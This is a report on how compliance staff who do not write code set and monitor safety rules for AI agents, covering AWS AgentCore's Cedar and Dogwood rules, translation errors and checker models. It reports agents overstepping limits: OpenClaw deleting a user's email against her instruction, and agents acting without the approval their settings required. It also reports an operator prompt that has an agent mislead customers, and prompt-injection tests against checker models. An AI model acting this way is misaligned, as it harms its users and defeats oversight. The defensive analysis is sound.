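# Setting and monitoring safety rules for AI agents without writing code

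## What an agent's safety policy is and who sets it

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools, which are software functions that look up an account, send an email, move money or delete a file. A company that runs an agent needs a safety policy, a set of rules on what the agent may do, must not do and must ask a person about first. The people responsible for these rules are often compliance officers, support managers or administrators who do not write code. Software companies sell them policy consoles for writing, switching on and changing rules, and dashboards that show what the agents did.

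An operator sets or monitors an agent's rules for an organisation without writing code. A policy owner is answerable for what a rule should achieve. One person often holds both roles but rarely builds or runs the system that applies the rule. It is still unclear whether the consoles work for such people, and what goes wrong when different people are responsible for a rule and the system that applies it.

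Products for building agents without code are already common. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 widely used agents. Thirteen of them are platforms that businesses use to automate their own work, and eight of those let the user build an agent on a visual canvas. Platforms for building agents generally leave customers to set the guardrails, which are the limits on what an agent may do or say.

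### A refund agent at work

*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) traces a conversation, taken from a standard set of test tasks, between a simulated customer and an airline's customer-service agent. The agent can look up customers and bookings and cancel a booking for a refund. The customer wants to cancel a reservation and get her money back, and she says she won't accept "no". The agent fetches the reservation, then her customer record, and then asks the booking system to cancel. Each of these steps is a tool call, which is a request to one tool with its inputs, here a reservation number or a customer's name. Only the cancellation would change the airline's records.

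Under the airline's policy, a passenger outside business class may cancel only within 24 hours of booking, with travel insurance, or if the airline cancelled a flight. This passenger had a basic economy ticket and no insurance, the 24 hours had passed, and the airline had not cancelled any of her flights. Uddin and colleagues had placed a check between the model and the booking system. It compared the proposed cancellation with the stored booking details, stopped it, and sent the reason back to the model. An enforcement point is a place in the running system where software checks a tool call against the rules and either lets it through or stops it.

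Most customer-service agents in research have no such check, according to Uddin and colleagues. The developer puts the policy into the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. The model must then find the relevant facts in a growing transcript and judge for itself whether the policy allows an action. It can retrieve the right record and still act wrongly three messages later.

Commercial platforms have begun to sell the separate check as a product. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a gateway outside the agent's code that intercepts every request passing through it, evaluates the request against the policy and logs the decision. In AWS's example of a refund agent, the gateway receives the tool call along with the caller's identity and role. AWS argues that the model cannot bypass such a checkpoint, and that auditors can verify it without studying the rest of the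 application.

The company, not the customer, has to set the rules for a customer-service agent. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, point out that such an agent has many users with different goals, and that a malicious user could use it as a proxy if each user's wishes determined what it was permitted to do. Someone at the company then has to put the rules into a form that the system can use.

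### Four kinds of control

The simplest form of safety policy is a switch or a field to fill in. Google Cloud's *Guardrails*, a manual page for a console on which companies build customer-facing agents, describes a safety setting with three levels (relaxed, balanced and strict) and a blocklist into which the operator types forbidden words. The operator also chooses whether the agent gives a fixed reply, hands over to another agent or composes an answer when a guardrail triggers. Such controls are hard to misunderstand, but they cover only what their designer thought of. Google's levels and lists act on the text that the customer and the agent write, so blocking the word "refund" stops the agent from talking about refunds but does not alone stop it from paying one. HubSpot's Breeze, which Staufer and colleagues examined as a case study, also has operators fill in templates, but it limits its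 agents' actions through tool permissions and user roles.

Rules written in prose are more flexible. The same Google page lets an operator write her own rule as natural-language instructions or as code. Fin, the customer-service agent of the software company Intercom, follows procedures that a support team writes in ordinary sentences. A language model interprets these sentences each time, so its decisions can vary or be wrong. Intercom's *Announcing major updates to Procedures and Simulations* acknowledges that "some steps need to be exact", such as approving a refund, and offers fixed IF/ELSE conditions for them. Yet the Intercom help page recommends plain instructions for almost everything and reserves conditions for major branches in a procedure, even though much of the money at stake in a refund policy often depends on small variations.

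A model working under a prose policy can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time, so an operator can learn little about the next run from one good trial. Uddin and colleagues ran each of their test tasks four times. With the policy in the prompt and no separate check, the model Kimi K2.5 succeeded in 57.5% of attempts at online-shop tasks, but it got only 24.6% of the tasks right all four times. These figures count every kind of failure, including forgotten steps, so they don't measure how often the model broke rules.

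Software can also translate the operator's prose into a formal rule, written in a language with exact meaning. Such a rule always gives the same verdict for the same request and history, but that verdict may be wrong if the translation changed the policy's meaning. Amazon's AgentCore offers this kind of translation, and *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (2025) describes a similar way to turn a company's written policy into code that runs checks before each tool call.

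Finally, with an approval prompt, the agent stops and a person says yes or no. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) lists this as one of three common designs, along with automatic review by a model and rules written in advance. HubSpot requires approval by default, but agents that start automatically, for instance when data changes, can run in the background without it.

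### From intention to record

A rule goes through the same stages whatever the control. Michael and Roesner sort permission systems by how a person specifies a policy, how the system derives its internal version, and how it enforces that version. An operator also has to consider what the rule's author wanted before specifying it, and what happened after the rule fired or failed to fire. These five stages are shown here for the airline's rule.

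| Link | The cancellation rule at this link |
|---|---|
| What the author intends | Presumably, that passengers on cheap tickets do not get their money back for a change of mind |
| The rule as written | Outside business class, cancel only within 24 hours of booking, with insurance, or if the airline cancelled a flight |
| The rule in machine form | Code that reads the cabin, booking time, insurance and flight status |
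| Its application to a live action | The code runs before the cancellation reaches the booking system |
| The record and response afterwards | The logged refusal, what the agent tells the customer, and what the staff do next |

Any link can fail while the other four hold.

Suppose the airline has promised refunds after a death in the family, but the policy owner has forgotten the promise and leaves it out of the policy. Even if her wording is clear, the code matches it exactly and the log is complete, the agent will refuse refunds that the airline owes. An agent can also faithfully carry out a dishonest policy. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a set of test tasks for business agents, includes a support desk whose operator instructs the agent never to tell customers that a refund was denied, but to say that the request is with Finance. An agent that follows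 this instruction deceives the customer, because nobody has sent the request to Finance.

Even when the intention behind a rule is sound, its wording can fail to achieve it. It is unclear from the sentence whether the 24 hours run from the first booking or from the latest change to it, which matters to a passenger who changed her flight this morning. In another task from the same benchmark, the policy requires Finance to approve larger refunds, but no such approval exists. If Finance has no procedure for giving approval, the rule effectively bans those refunds, even though it is worded as a condition.

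In the airline example, the coded check differs slightly from the written policy. The policy, as Uddin and colleagues summarise it, covers flights that the airline cancelled, while the check they describe looks for flights with a status of cancelled or delayed. This made no difference to the customer in the trace, whose flights were neither. But if the code accepts a delay as a ground for cancelling, a passenger whose flight leaves late will get a refund that the written rule does not grant. Someone who reads only the policy document would not find this out. Rules can also be lost entirely at this stage. The researchers wrote 28 checks for their four kinds of business, but none for telehealth.

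A safety check works only on the routes where it runs. AWS's gateway covers only the traffic that passes through it, so if an engineer connects a second refund tool directly, the agent can issue refunds through that tool unchecked, even though the rule is still switched on in the console. Michael and Roesner found a similar gap when they tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT asked for explicit approval of every action that a permission covered. In agent mode, where it controlled a remote browser, they could not set any permissions, and it opened Gmail without asking.

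Someone or something has to handle each refusal. The airline check's message to the model suggested, among other things, adding insurance first "if eligible". The customer then demanded to add insurance and cancel afterwards. The agent declined and passed her to a human supervisor, but a more easily swayed agent might have treated the refusal as instructions for getting round the rule. The company also can't learn from refusals that nobody reads about. Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 agents they studied offered no monitoring of use, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit. Four, including HubSpot's Breeze, had no documented way to stop a running agent.

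Staufer and colleagues observe that with a product like Breeze, the vendor cannot foresee every setting in which a business will use the agents, and the business cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves.

### What 21 products offer

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the broadest count of these controls, covering the public documentation of 21 agent products as of April 2026, 59 academic papers and 26 security add-ons. Sixteen of the products have scope settings, which limit the tools, files or networks an agent can reach. Fifteen ask for approval while the agent runs, and 14 accept written policies. None of the products labels data as trusted or untrusted, or automatically checks each action against the user's original request, though researchers favour both mechanisms.

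Wang and colleagues are not reassured by these numbers. They argue that users must choose between a formal language, which can be enforced reliably but which ordinary users cannot write, and prose, which is easy to write but often poorly enforced. Many products rely solely on the model to follow the written policy, which Wang and colleagues compare to asking the agent to promise to behave. Automatic translation into formal rules has not solved the problem. In AgentSpec, one system they cite, model-generated rules captured about 71% of the constraints needed. They conclude that an end user cannot get dependable enforcement "without first becoming a developer".

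That conclusion may not apply to a compliance officer, because the sample is weighted heavily towards coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Devin, whose users are mostly programmers working on their own projects. These users usually write the rules and run the agent themselves, so the policy owner and the engineer are rarely different people. The survey does include two administrators' consoles, Cursor's and Amazon Bedrock's, whose settings the surrounding system enforces, but Wang and colleagues count their users as security experts. The figure of 14 also counts some products more than once. In the table of written policies, Claude Code fills three rows and Cursor two, so the 14 product rows cover only 11 products, and the true share may be closer to half than to two thirds.

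Wide adoption also doesn't prove that people are in charge. Wang and colleagues write that no deployed system trusts a model alone to determine whether an action is safe. A few weeks later, Michael and Roesner set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but the chatbot still created an email draft without asking them. The request had a tag that marked it as needing no approval. The only other settings were to always allow the tool or to block it, so they could prevent this only by blocking the tool.

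Research prototypes do somewhat better. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 of them (a different 21) for three properties: little effort for the user, a formally grounded policy, and enforcement that gives the same result every time. Several had two of these properties, but none had all three.

### Who should write the rules

There are two reasonable views of what follows for a company with a refund agent.

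On one view, the people who own a rule should write it. A support manager knows what the cancellation policy is for and which complaints it causes. She could say at once whether it covers a delayed flight, whereas a programmer would have to ask or guess. Handing the rule to engineers also takes time, and refund terms may change with a season or a promotion while the request waits in their queue. Intercom uses this argument to sell Fin, claiming that support teams can use it to automate refund eligibility checks "without writing code or filing engineering tickets". This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but Wang and colleagues independently support part of the argument. They hold that having a person state a limit directly leaves less room for error than having a model infer it.

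The opposing view is that a rule which stops payments is software, however it appears on screen, and needs an engineer's testing and review. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) starts from the premise that policies placed in prompts are not guaranteed to be enforced, and has its rules written in a formal logic language instead. Engineers also have to settle questions that a support manager has no reason to know exist. Uddin and colleagues, for instance, had to decide what the check should do when the agent has not yet looked up a fact that the rule depends on. They let the call go through unless the rule demands explicit evidence. TechTarget's *The AI agent governance gap* is an interview with David Baum, who heads a company that sells agent-governance software and so also has a commercial interest. He recommends enforcing policy as code, with a named person accountable for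 every agent and technical oversight inside each department.

Engineering does not guarantee a good result either. The stored facts and coded checks together raised Kimi K2.5's success on online-shop tasks from 57.5% to 70.6% of attempts. On telephone-company tasks, its success fell from 90.8% to 76.5%, and two other models also did worse on those tasks. Most of the remaining failures were steps the agent should have taken but did not. The support manager, who hears from the customers, may well be the one who has to notice these omissions.

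The disagreement is largely about whether an operator who cannot read code can tell that the system's rule is the one she meant. If she can, there is a strong case for letting her write it while engineers maintain the underlying system. Otherwise, a console that is easier to use mainly lets her make mistakes faster. Wang and colleagues suggest a compromise in which experts write templates with exact meanings and operators choose one and fill in the values, but they have neither built this nor tested it with users. For the airline, a template with a field for the number of hours would work well, but the policy owner could not use it to add an exception for delayed flights.

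## A bank's written rules turned into enforced permissions in Amazon's AgentCore

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has published sample sentences from a company's policy document next to the formal rules that its product, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, made from them. Anyone can compare the two and check whether an operator who doesn't read code could confirm that the rule in force is the one she meant.

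AWS aims the product partly at such operators. When it released a preview in December 2025, its *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) named compliance teams among those who could "set up, understand, and audit rules". Three months later, its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) claimed that security, compliance and operations teams could define rules without modifying the agent's code. However, a translator mainly helps people set up rules, which is a different skill from understanding them.

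### The check at the gateway

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the language model as an untrusted actor. The model can confidently propose a harmful action, and it can follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a message or a tool's reply. AWS therefore keeps the rules outside the model in a policy engine, a collection of rules that an engineer attaches to the gateway. The engine allows or denies each tool call, and the agent never sees the rules.

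AWS writes these rules in Cedar, its open-source language for permissions. According to AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, Cedar has no loops and cannot open files or network connections, so a badly written rule can wrongly allow or deny a request but cannot do other damage.

AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* gives operators three principles for how Cedar rules combine: the engine denies calls by default, allows a call only if it matches at least one permit rule, and denies any call that matches a forbid rule, even if it also matches permits. Forbid rules are useful even though the engine denies by default, because they still block calls if somebody later writes a permit that is too broad.

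These principles can confuse someone who is used to policy documents. A bank clerk who reads seven rules about trades assumes that a trade has to satisfy all seven. In Cedar, a request has to match only one permit. If one permit allows refunds under $500 and another allows directors to make refunds, a director can refund $5,000. When several conditions must all hold, the author has to put them in the same permit or enforce them with forbids.

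### One refund rule, clause by clause

The AWS manual gives a rule that lets the user "refund-agent" process refunds of less than $500. The translator turns it into the following parts, where "principal" is Cedar's term for whoever makes the request.

| In the sentence | In the Cedar rule | What the engine checks |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | `permit` | A match counts in favour of the call |
| principal | `principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser` | The caller has signed in through OAuth, a common login standard |
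| with username "refund-agent" | `principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent"` | The caller's login carries exactly this name |
| to process refunds | `RefundTool___process_refund` | The call is to this function of this tool |
| (no counterpart) | `resource == AgentCore::Gateway::…` | The call came through one particular gateway |
| less than $500 | `context.input.amount < 500` | The number in the "amount" field is below 500 |

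A patient reader can follow most of this without training. The rule blocks a refund of exactly $500, as the sentence implies. The translator added the gateway, which the sentence doesn't mention, and replaced "refunds" with the name of one function. If the company also has a tool that issues store credit, this rule doesn't cover it. The translator also dropped the dollar sign, since the engine only compares numbers.

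Much of AWS's advice on wording needs no knowledge of code either. Its manual advises against "Allow transfers when the amount is reasonable" because no data field records whether an amount is reasonable, and it recommends adding brackets to conditions of the form "A or B and C". Classmethod's *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore #AWSreInvent* reports a quick trial by an outside consultant, who asked the console to allow viewing order information but prohibit updates and new orders. It returned one permit rule and one forbid rule. The consultant found this convenient for a first draft, though he could not tell how much the translator would handle.

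### From a controls document to Dogwood

A Cedar rule checks one request at a time, so it can't express many of the rules a bank cares about. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes a runaway agent that makes dozens of trades in a loop. Each trade passes when checked alone, and nothing tracks the total. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, a language that adds conditions on what the agent has already done. Every valid Cedar rule is also a valid Dogwood rule.

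AWS extended its translator at the same time. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (republished by the AI Hub of HKU SPACE, a Hong Kong college) demonstrates the extended translator on an imaginary retail bank. The bank's agent verifies callers, opens disputes, refunds disputed charges, moves money between a customer's own accounts and asks a supervisor to approve a charge. The compliance team supplies the written controls it already uses for human staff.

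The translator first splits the document into sentences that each state one rule, because one clause often contains several obligations. It then sets aside the sentences that Dogwood can't express. AWS does this before translation because such a sentence might otherwise become a formal rule that passes every technical check but enforces the wrong thing. The translator turns the remaining sentences into Dogwood using a schema, which lists each tool's name, inputs and outputs. A compiler then checks that each rule is grammatical and uses only names in the schema. If the compiler rejects a rule, the translator gets the error messages and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. The compliance team receives the finished rules, each next to its original sentence, and a list of the sentences that the translator set aside.

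Of these steps, only the compiler's check gives the same result every time. The others depend on interpretation, which the translator can do well. For example, one of the bank's rules prohibits a transfer unless the agent has verified the caller's identity "for that same account" in the previous 15 minutes. The generated rule requires a completed verification with a positive result, and the verified account must match the one in the transfer request. A hurried engineer could easily have left out the match between accounts.

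### Cents, attempts and simultaneous transfers

The bank allows refunds only between 9:00 and 17:00 UTC, and only "for amounts of $2,500 or less". The amount limit becomes `context.input.amount <= 2500`. AWS notes that the engine compares the amount in whatever units the tool uses, so the document and the tool must use the same units.

They may well not agree. The schema describes the amount as a whole number, and a bank can only write a $12.50 refund as a whole number by counting in cents. In that case, the rule's limit of 2500 caps refunds at $25. The compiler accepts the rule because 2500 is a valid whole number either way. The same mistake in the bank's rule on supervisors, which requires approval for refunds above $500, would send every refund above $5 to a supervisor. Customers and supervisors would complain within a day, so somebody would probably find the error. The reverse mistake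 is more dangerous because no customer would complain about a limit that is too high. If the bank corrects the limit to 250,000 cents and an engineer later connects a new refund tool that counts in dollars, the limit becomes $250,000.

Another written rule blocks a transfer if the total "transferred" in the past 12 hours would exceed $50,000. The wording leaves unclear whether "transferred" includes transfers that the gateway refused or that failed at the bank. A Dogwood rule must specify which events to count, because the engine stores separate ones for requests, successful responses and errors. The translated rule adds up requests, so it includes every transfer the agent attempted, which AWS considers the safer reading for a cap.

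AWS's documents don't agree on what this choice means. *Authoring temporal policies* states that the engine records a request event "for each authorized request" and an error event when it denies one. "Authorized" might only mean that the request went through the authorisation step, whatever the outcome, which would reconcile the two accounts. Suppose a customer asks to move $60,000 when she meant $6,000. The gateway refuses, and she corrects the amount. If refused attempts count, her total is now $66,000, and the agent can't move her $6,000 until the first attempt is 12 hours old or a new session begins. If they don't count, the corrected transfer goes through. A policy owner can't tell which will happen by reading the rule, so somebody has to test it.

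A spending cap that counts only completed transfers can be exceeded, according to an AWS warning described in InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*. If an agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment under a $5,000 cap, none has been completed when the engine checks the next, so all three pass and the total reaches $6,000.

| Transfer | Completed so far | Verdict if the rule adds up completed transfers | Requested so far, with this one | Verdict if the rule adds up requests |
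|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $2,000 | $0 | Allow | $2,000 | Allow |
| Second $2,000 | $0 | Allow | $4,000 | Allow |
| Third $2,000 | $0 | Allow | $6,000 | Deny |

The first version of the rule allows three transfers totalling $6,000 despite a $5,000 cap. The two versions differ in one word, `response` or `request`. AgentCore handles only one authorisation request at a time in each session, but the engine can still approve all three transfers before the first one settles.

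AWS advises policy authors to state whether they mean the attempt or the outcome. For a cap on transfers, a compliance officer could reasonably answer "the outcome", because the cap exists to limit how much money moves. Even if the translator followed that answer exactly, the cap would fail as soon as the agent sent several transfers at once. AWS adds that caps are usually about attempts, but the reason is how software handles simultaneous requests, which a compliance officer would not normally need to know.

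The $50,000 cap has a larger problem than its wording. AgentCore checks Dogwood rules against the history of only one session, and the bank's engineers decide what a session is. AWS recommends keeping sessions as narrow as possible. If the bank treats each conversation as a session, a customer can move $40,000, end the chat, start another and move $40,000 more, because the 12-hour cap applies to each conversation separately. AWS's manual warns that a limit of this kind is "not a security control against a determined caller", because whoever supplies the session number can start a new session and reset the count. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that adding or updating any rule about past actions also ends the active sessions, and that new ones begin with an empty history. If a compliance officer tightens one such rule, the running totals under all the others therefore return to zero.

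### What a policy owner could spot

AWS asks the person who owns the document to read each generated rule next to its sentence. This would catch a wrong number or a missing condition, but not a mix-up between dollars and cents, because 2500 in the rule appears to match $2,500 in the sentence. It also wouldn't reveal the session boundary, which doesn't appear in either text. The word `request` does appear, but a reader who doesn't know that `response` was the alternative would have little reason to question it.

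A generated rule can also match the bank's written sentence and still allow something the bank never intended. The bank's controls require a supervisor's approval "for that charge" within the last 30 minutes before a refund of more than $500, and the generated rule checks exactly this. But a refund doesn't use up the approval, and the approval tool receives only the charge number, not an amount. The bank's other rules allow up to $2,500 per refund and three refund attempts per account per hour. Together, these rules would let the agent refund the same charge three times on one approval and pay out $7,500, unless the refund tool rejects duplicates. The bank wrote its controls for clerks, who presumably know not to refund a charge more than once, so it had no reason to include a rule against it.

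AWS's own staff seem to have found such rules hard to check. *Securing AI agents with temporal policies*, signed by a product manager and two engineers, works through seven controls for a private bank whose agent helps advisers trade for clients. At least three of the seven rules, in the copy that HKU SPACE republished, do something other than what the text above them describes:

- The agent should lose the power to trade after 15 minutes without contact from the adviser. The rule permits trades *unless* the adviser has been in contact within 15 minutes, which is the reverse.
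- Trades in one session should not exceed $60,000 in total. The rule adds up a cost field from the agent's price lookups and leaves out the trades.
- A trade must use a portfolio number that the client database returned. The rule compares the client profile number in the two requests and never looks at the portfolio number.

The rules also fail in combination. Five of the seven permit the same trading action, and Cedar needs only one of them to match. An agent that has fetched a price in the last 30 seconds satisfies the permit about fresh prices, so it could make a $30,000 trade without the approval that another rule requires for large trades. The article says a request goes ahead "if all policies permit", but AWS's manual requires only one matching permit and no matching forbid. Copying may have introduced some of these errors, but it probably didn't replace trades with price lookups. AWS's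 manual includes a $60,000 cap that correctly adds up transfers, so Cedar can express this kind of limit.

If specialists can publish a reversed rule, it isn't realistic to expect a compliance officer to find one by reading. She could instead write a table of test cases, which requires no knowledge of Dogwood, and software could run the rule against it. The AWS article prints a small table of this kind next to each rule, with cases such as a trade attempted 20 minutes after the adviser's last contact and the expected verdict "DENY". The reversed rule would fail on the first line. Such a table helps only with cases that somebody thought to include, and a policy owner is more likely to think of the 20-minute absence than of three transfers in the same second.

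### Four kinds of rule that AWS sets aside

AWS describes four common reasons why its software cannot enforce a sentence.

Some written rules, such as an instruction to act in the customer's best financial interest, name no tool, field or caller that the engine could check. AWS would put this one in the agent's instructions, training and evaluations, where a model has to interpret it.

Other sentences call for something other than allowing or refusing a request. A bank may want the agent to remove a Social Security number from a dispute description before storing the description. The engine can stop the agent from filing a description that contains such a number, but it can't edit the text.

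Dogwood also can't express some precisely worded rules, such as AWS's example of a ban on wire transfers at weekends and on US federal bank holidays. It can compare times of day, but it can't check the day of the week and has no holiday calendar. This also affects the bank's refund rule, because a refund at noon on a Sunday falls within "business hours" as the document defines them. InfoQ reports that AWS plans to add time windows tied to the clock, which would let a limit restart at midnight.

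The last kind of rule covers more than a single session. AWS gives the example of at most ten transfers per day across all of a customer's concurrent sessions, and says that no rewording can fix this. Yet the translator accepted the bank's $50,000 cap, which also reads as a limit on everything a customer transfers in 12 hours. The only difference is that the ten-transfer rule explicitly mentions all sessions. The translator therefore gives a warning for that rule, but turns the less explicit cap into a rule that is weaker than it looks.

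AWS suggests rewriting a rejected sentence, moving it to another control or leaving it for people to handle. A rejected permission gets noticed because the agent can't do its job without it, but a rejected prohibition can go unnoticed. If the translator rejects the weekend ban, for example, weekend transfers continue under whatever permit already covers transfers. Someone therefore needs to be responsible for the list of rejected sentences as well as the list of rules.

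AgentCore also limits each policy engine to 25 rules about past actions, according to AWS's documentation. Each rule can have up to three conditions on the past and a window of at most 24 hours, so a bank that wants to limit transfers over a month has to do it elsewhere.

### Checks before a rule takes effect

AWS warns that a rule can pass technical validation and still be wrong, because validation shows that the rule is well-formed and uses real names but "doesn't confirm that the policy says what its author meant". Two other checks test more than this.

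Automated reasoning uses mathematical logic to check whether a statement follows from a set of rules for every possible request. A tester could try a hundred refunds and still miss one over $2,500 that the bank's agent would be allowed to make. Automated reasoning can in principle prove that no such refund is possible, or produce an example of one. It can also find rules that contradict each other. However, it can't detect that the author meant dollars if the system records amounts in cents. A proof that no amount above 2,500 passes would still be correct, but the actual limit would be $25.

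The rules that most need formal analysis are the ones it can't cover. According to InfoQ, Dogwood's conditions on past actions don't work with Cedar's analysis tools, and a set of rules that uses such conditions can no longer be formally analysed. AWS gave this as its reason for building a separate language instead of extending Cedar. A Cedar rule always gives the same verdict on the same request, so the analysis only has to cover all possible single requests. But the verdict on a transfer subject to the $50,000 cap also depends on the amount and timing of every earlier transfer, so the analysis would have to cover all possible histories, which can be of any length.

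AWS's newest product in this area, Greenlight, went into preview at the start of December 2026. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes how a language model drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and logs, and automated reasoning then flags conflicts between the rules. Before accepting a proposed change, teams can see which scenarios and recorded tool calls it would block. A policy owner can judge this evidence, because she can recognise a legitimate refund on a list of blocked calls. But developers reach Greenlight through coding tools such as Kiro, Claude Code and Codex, so a compliance officer would probably need an engineer to show her the list. It is unclear whether Greenlight's reasoning covers Dogwood's conditions on past actions.

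Log-only mode lets an operator test a rule on real traffic. The engine evaluates each call and records what it would have decided, but doesn't stop anything. AWS recommends testing rules this way before production. An operator can set the mode for the whole engine or for a single rule, but should use it only to test new rules, because switching an existing rule to log-only removes its protection.

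Log-only mode readily exposes rules that are too strict. If the refund limit is mistakenly set in cents, the log will fill with refusals of ordinary refunds within hours, and a support manager will recognize the mistake at once. Rules that are too loose are harder to find, because the log lists a harmful call as allowed among thousands that were rightly allowed, and somebody has to look for it. Rare events, such as three simultaneous transfers near the cap, may not occur until after the trial, when the rule is already live.

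A log-only trial also can't show how the agent reacts to a refusal, because the agent never receives one. In the airline example, the agent had to respond to a refusal and then to a customer who looked for a way round it. If a rule caps attempts and refused attempts count, an agent that keeps retrying after a refusal would push the customer's total up further, but the trial would contain no such retries.

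### How often translation goes wrong

AWS's article on the translator gives no figure for its accuracy. TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'* (2026) quotes AWS making a bolder claim for Greenlight, that its accuracy means agents "can be trusted with even high-stakes tasks", without a number to support it. In Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I* (2026), Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, argues that when one provider supplies the infrastructure, the system that runs the agents and the security controls, customers still need ways to test whether the controls work as intended.

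In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), two researchers at Apple, had a language model translate 372 sentences about who may do what into Rego, another widely used policy language. The sentences come from ACRE, an existing research collection in which people have marked the subject, action and resource of each sentence. With a single prompt, the model produced a correct rule for 15.3% of the sentences. The researchers then built a pipeline that, much like AWS's, splits the text, checks names against a schema, compiles the result and sends errors back for repair. It also generates and runs tests for each rule. The pipeline's success rate was 50.3%.

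A rule counted as correct if it compiled, passed a style checker, allowed a request that it should allow and refused one that it should refuse. Some of the failures may therefore be matters of style, which would make the pipeline look worse than it is. But the pipeline writes and repairs its own tests, and Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge that passing them doesn't establish that a rule means the same as the original sentence. If the model misread the sentence, the test may contain the same misreading.

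The paper's account of how rules fail is more useful to a bank than the overall score, because the faulty rules it describes still compile without errors. The model may drop a qualifier such as "when assigned", so the rule covers more cases than the original sentence. It may turn "the assigned nurse" into anyone with the role of nurse, or write a prohibition that never takes effect. With the single prompt, the model got 62.5% of prohibitions wrong. The pipeline got 87.5% of them right, along with all of the rules that depended on ownership or status. These percentages would fit groups of as few as eight, five and nine rules, so the perfect scores may be based on very few rules. The paper also claims that the pipeline's safeguards reduced such failures to zero, which is hard to reconcile with getting only 87.5% of prohibitions right.

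Cedar's design prevents one of the failures in the paper. In Rego, a rule without an explicit default can leave a request undecided, and some systems then let it through, whereas Cedar denies it. Cedar doesn't prevent a rule from dropping a qualifier or confusing one nurse with all nurses. The study's examples concern single requests, so they provide little evidence about caps and sequences. The 71% that Wang and colleagues cite for AgentSpec doesn't fit this case any better, because it measures how many constraints the model found, and a rule can capture a constraint but set the wrong limit.

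These figures are not error rates for AgentCore's translator, which may be considerably better. But a bank needs the whole document to be right. If a translator got each rule right 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would translate a 20-rule document without a mistake only about 36% of the time. Otherwise, the compliance officer would see at least one wrong rule next to a sentence she knows to be right.

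## Plain-language rules applied by a model, and experts who write them

A compliance officer who can't check a formal rule could leave it in ordinary English and have a language model apply it. The system then uses the text she approved, with no translation step that could confuse dollars with cents. But the model has to interpret the rule again for every message or action, whereas AWS's translator interprets a sentence once, before the rule takes effect, and people can inspect the result.

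Suppose the airline forbids its agent from promising a refund that Finance has not approved, and the agent drafts the reply "Your money should be with you by Friday." Software sends the rule and the draft to a model, often with the earlier conversation. The model returns a verdict, such as the number of the broken rule, and sometimes an explanation. The software then sends the draft, blocks it or passes the customer to a person. A Cedar rule could not settle whether "should be with you by Friday" is a promise, because no field in the booking system records that. A model can, though its verdict might be different if the agent had written "by the end of the week".

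### The agent's instructions or a separate checker

A company can put a rule in the agent's own instructions or give it to a second model that only checks. If the rule is in the agent's instructions, the model that serves the customer reads it along with the rest of the conversation and produces no separate verdict to log. A customer who disputes the rule is arguing with the model that has to apply it. With a separate checker, software supplies the rule again at each check, so a long conversation can't push it out of the model's context.

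In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) built checkers of this kind for agents. Each checker receives the policy as trusted instructions. It also receives, in a marked-off area, the record of what the user asked, what the agent did and what the tools returned. It should treat any instructions in that record only as evidence. As in Dogwood, a failed refund call breaks a rule against attempting refunds but not a rule against completing them.

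A separate checker still reads text that an attacker may have written. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of freely downloadable checking models, and the *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that the customer's own definitions and thresholds guide each decision. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which a user's message tried to make the model output "access granted" against its standing instructions. The larger model resisted in 72.8% of cases and the smaller one in 51.2%, and both did worse than the general-purpose models OpenAI built them from. OpenAI tested the models as chatbots, a use it advises against, so the figures don't show how often hostile text would reverse a checker's verdict, but they are a reason not to assume that a checker is immune.

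Checkers can also look for steps the agent left out. Such omissions caused most of the remaining failures in the tests by Uddin and colleagues. Google Cloud offers a supervisor agent that watches for missed tool calls. In blocking mode, the software holds back the agent's reply until the supervisor has finished. In non-blocking mode, the agent carries on without waiting, so a customer could hear that her refund is on its way before the supervisor notices that the agent never requested it.

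### A safety researcher's deleted email

In February 2026, the OpenClaw agent running on Summer Yue's Mac mini began deleting her email without her approval. Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence safety lab, had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete from her inbox, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". She couldn't stop the deletions from her phone, so she ran to the computer and killed the processes there. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reproduces her posts about the incident.

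The instruction was clear, and it had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so in a long session the agent compresses what came earlier, a process called compaction. Yue's explanation is that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the compressed version left out her instruction. The test inbox was too small to trigger it, so she could not have found the problem there. If the mail tool itself had required confirmation for each deletion, compaction could not have removed the rule.

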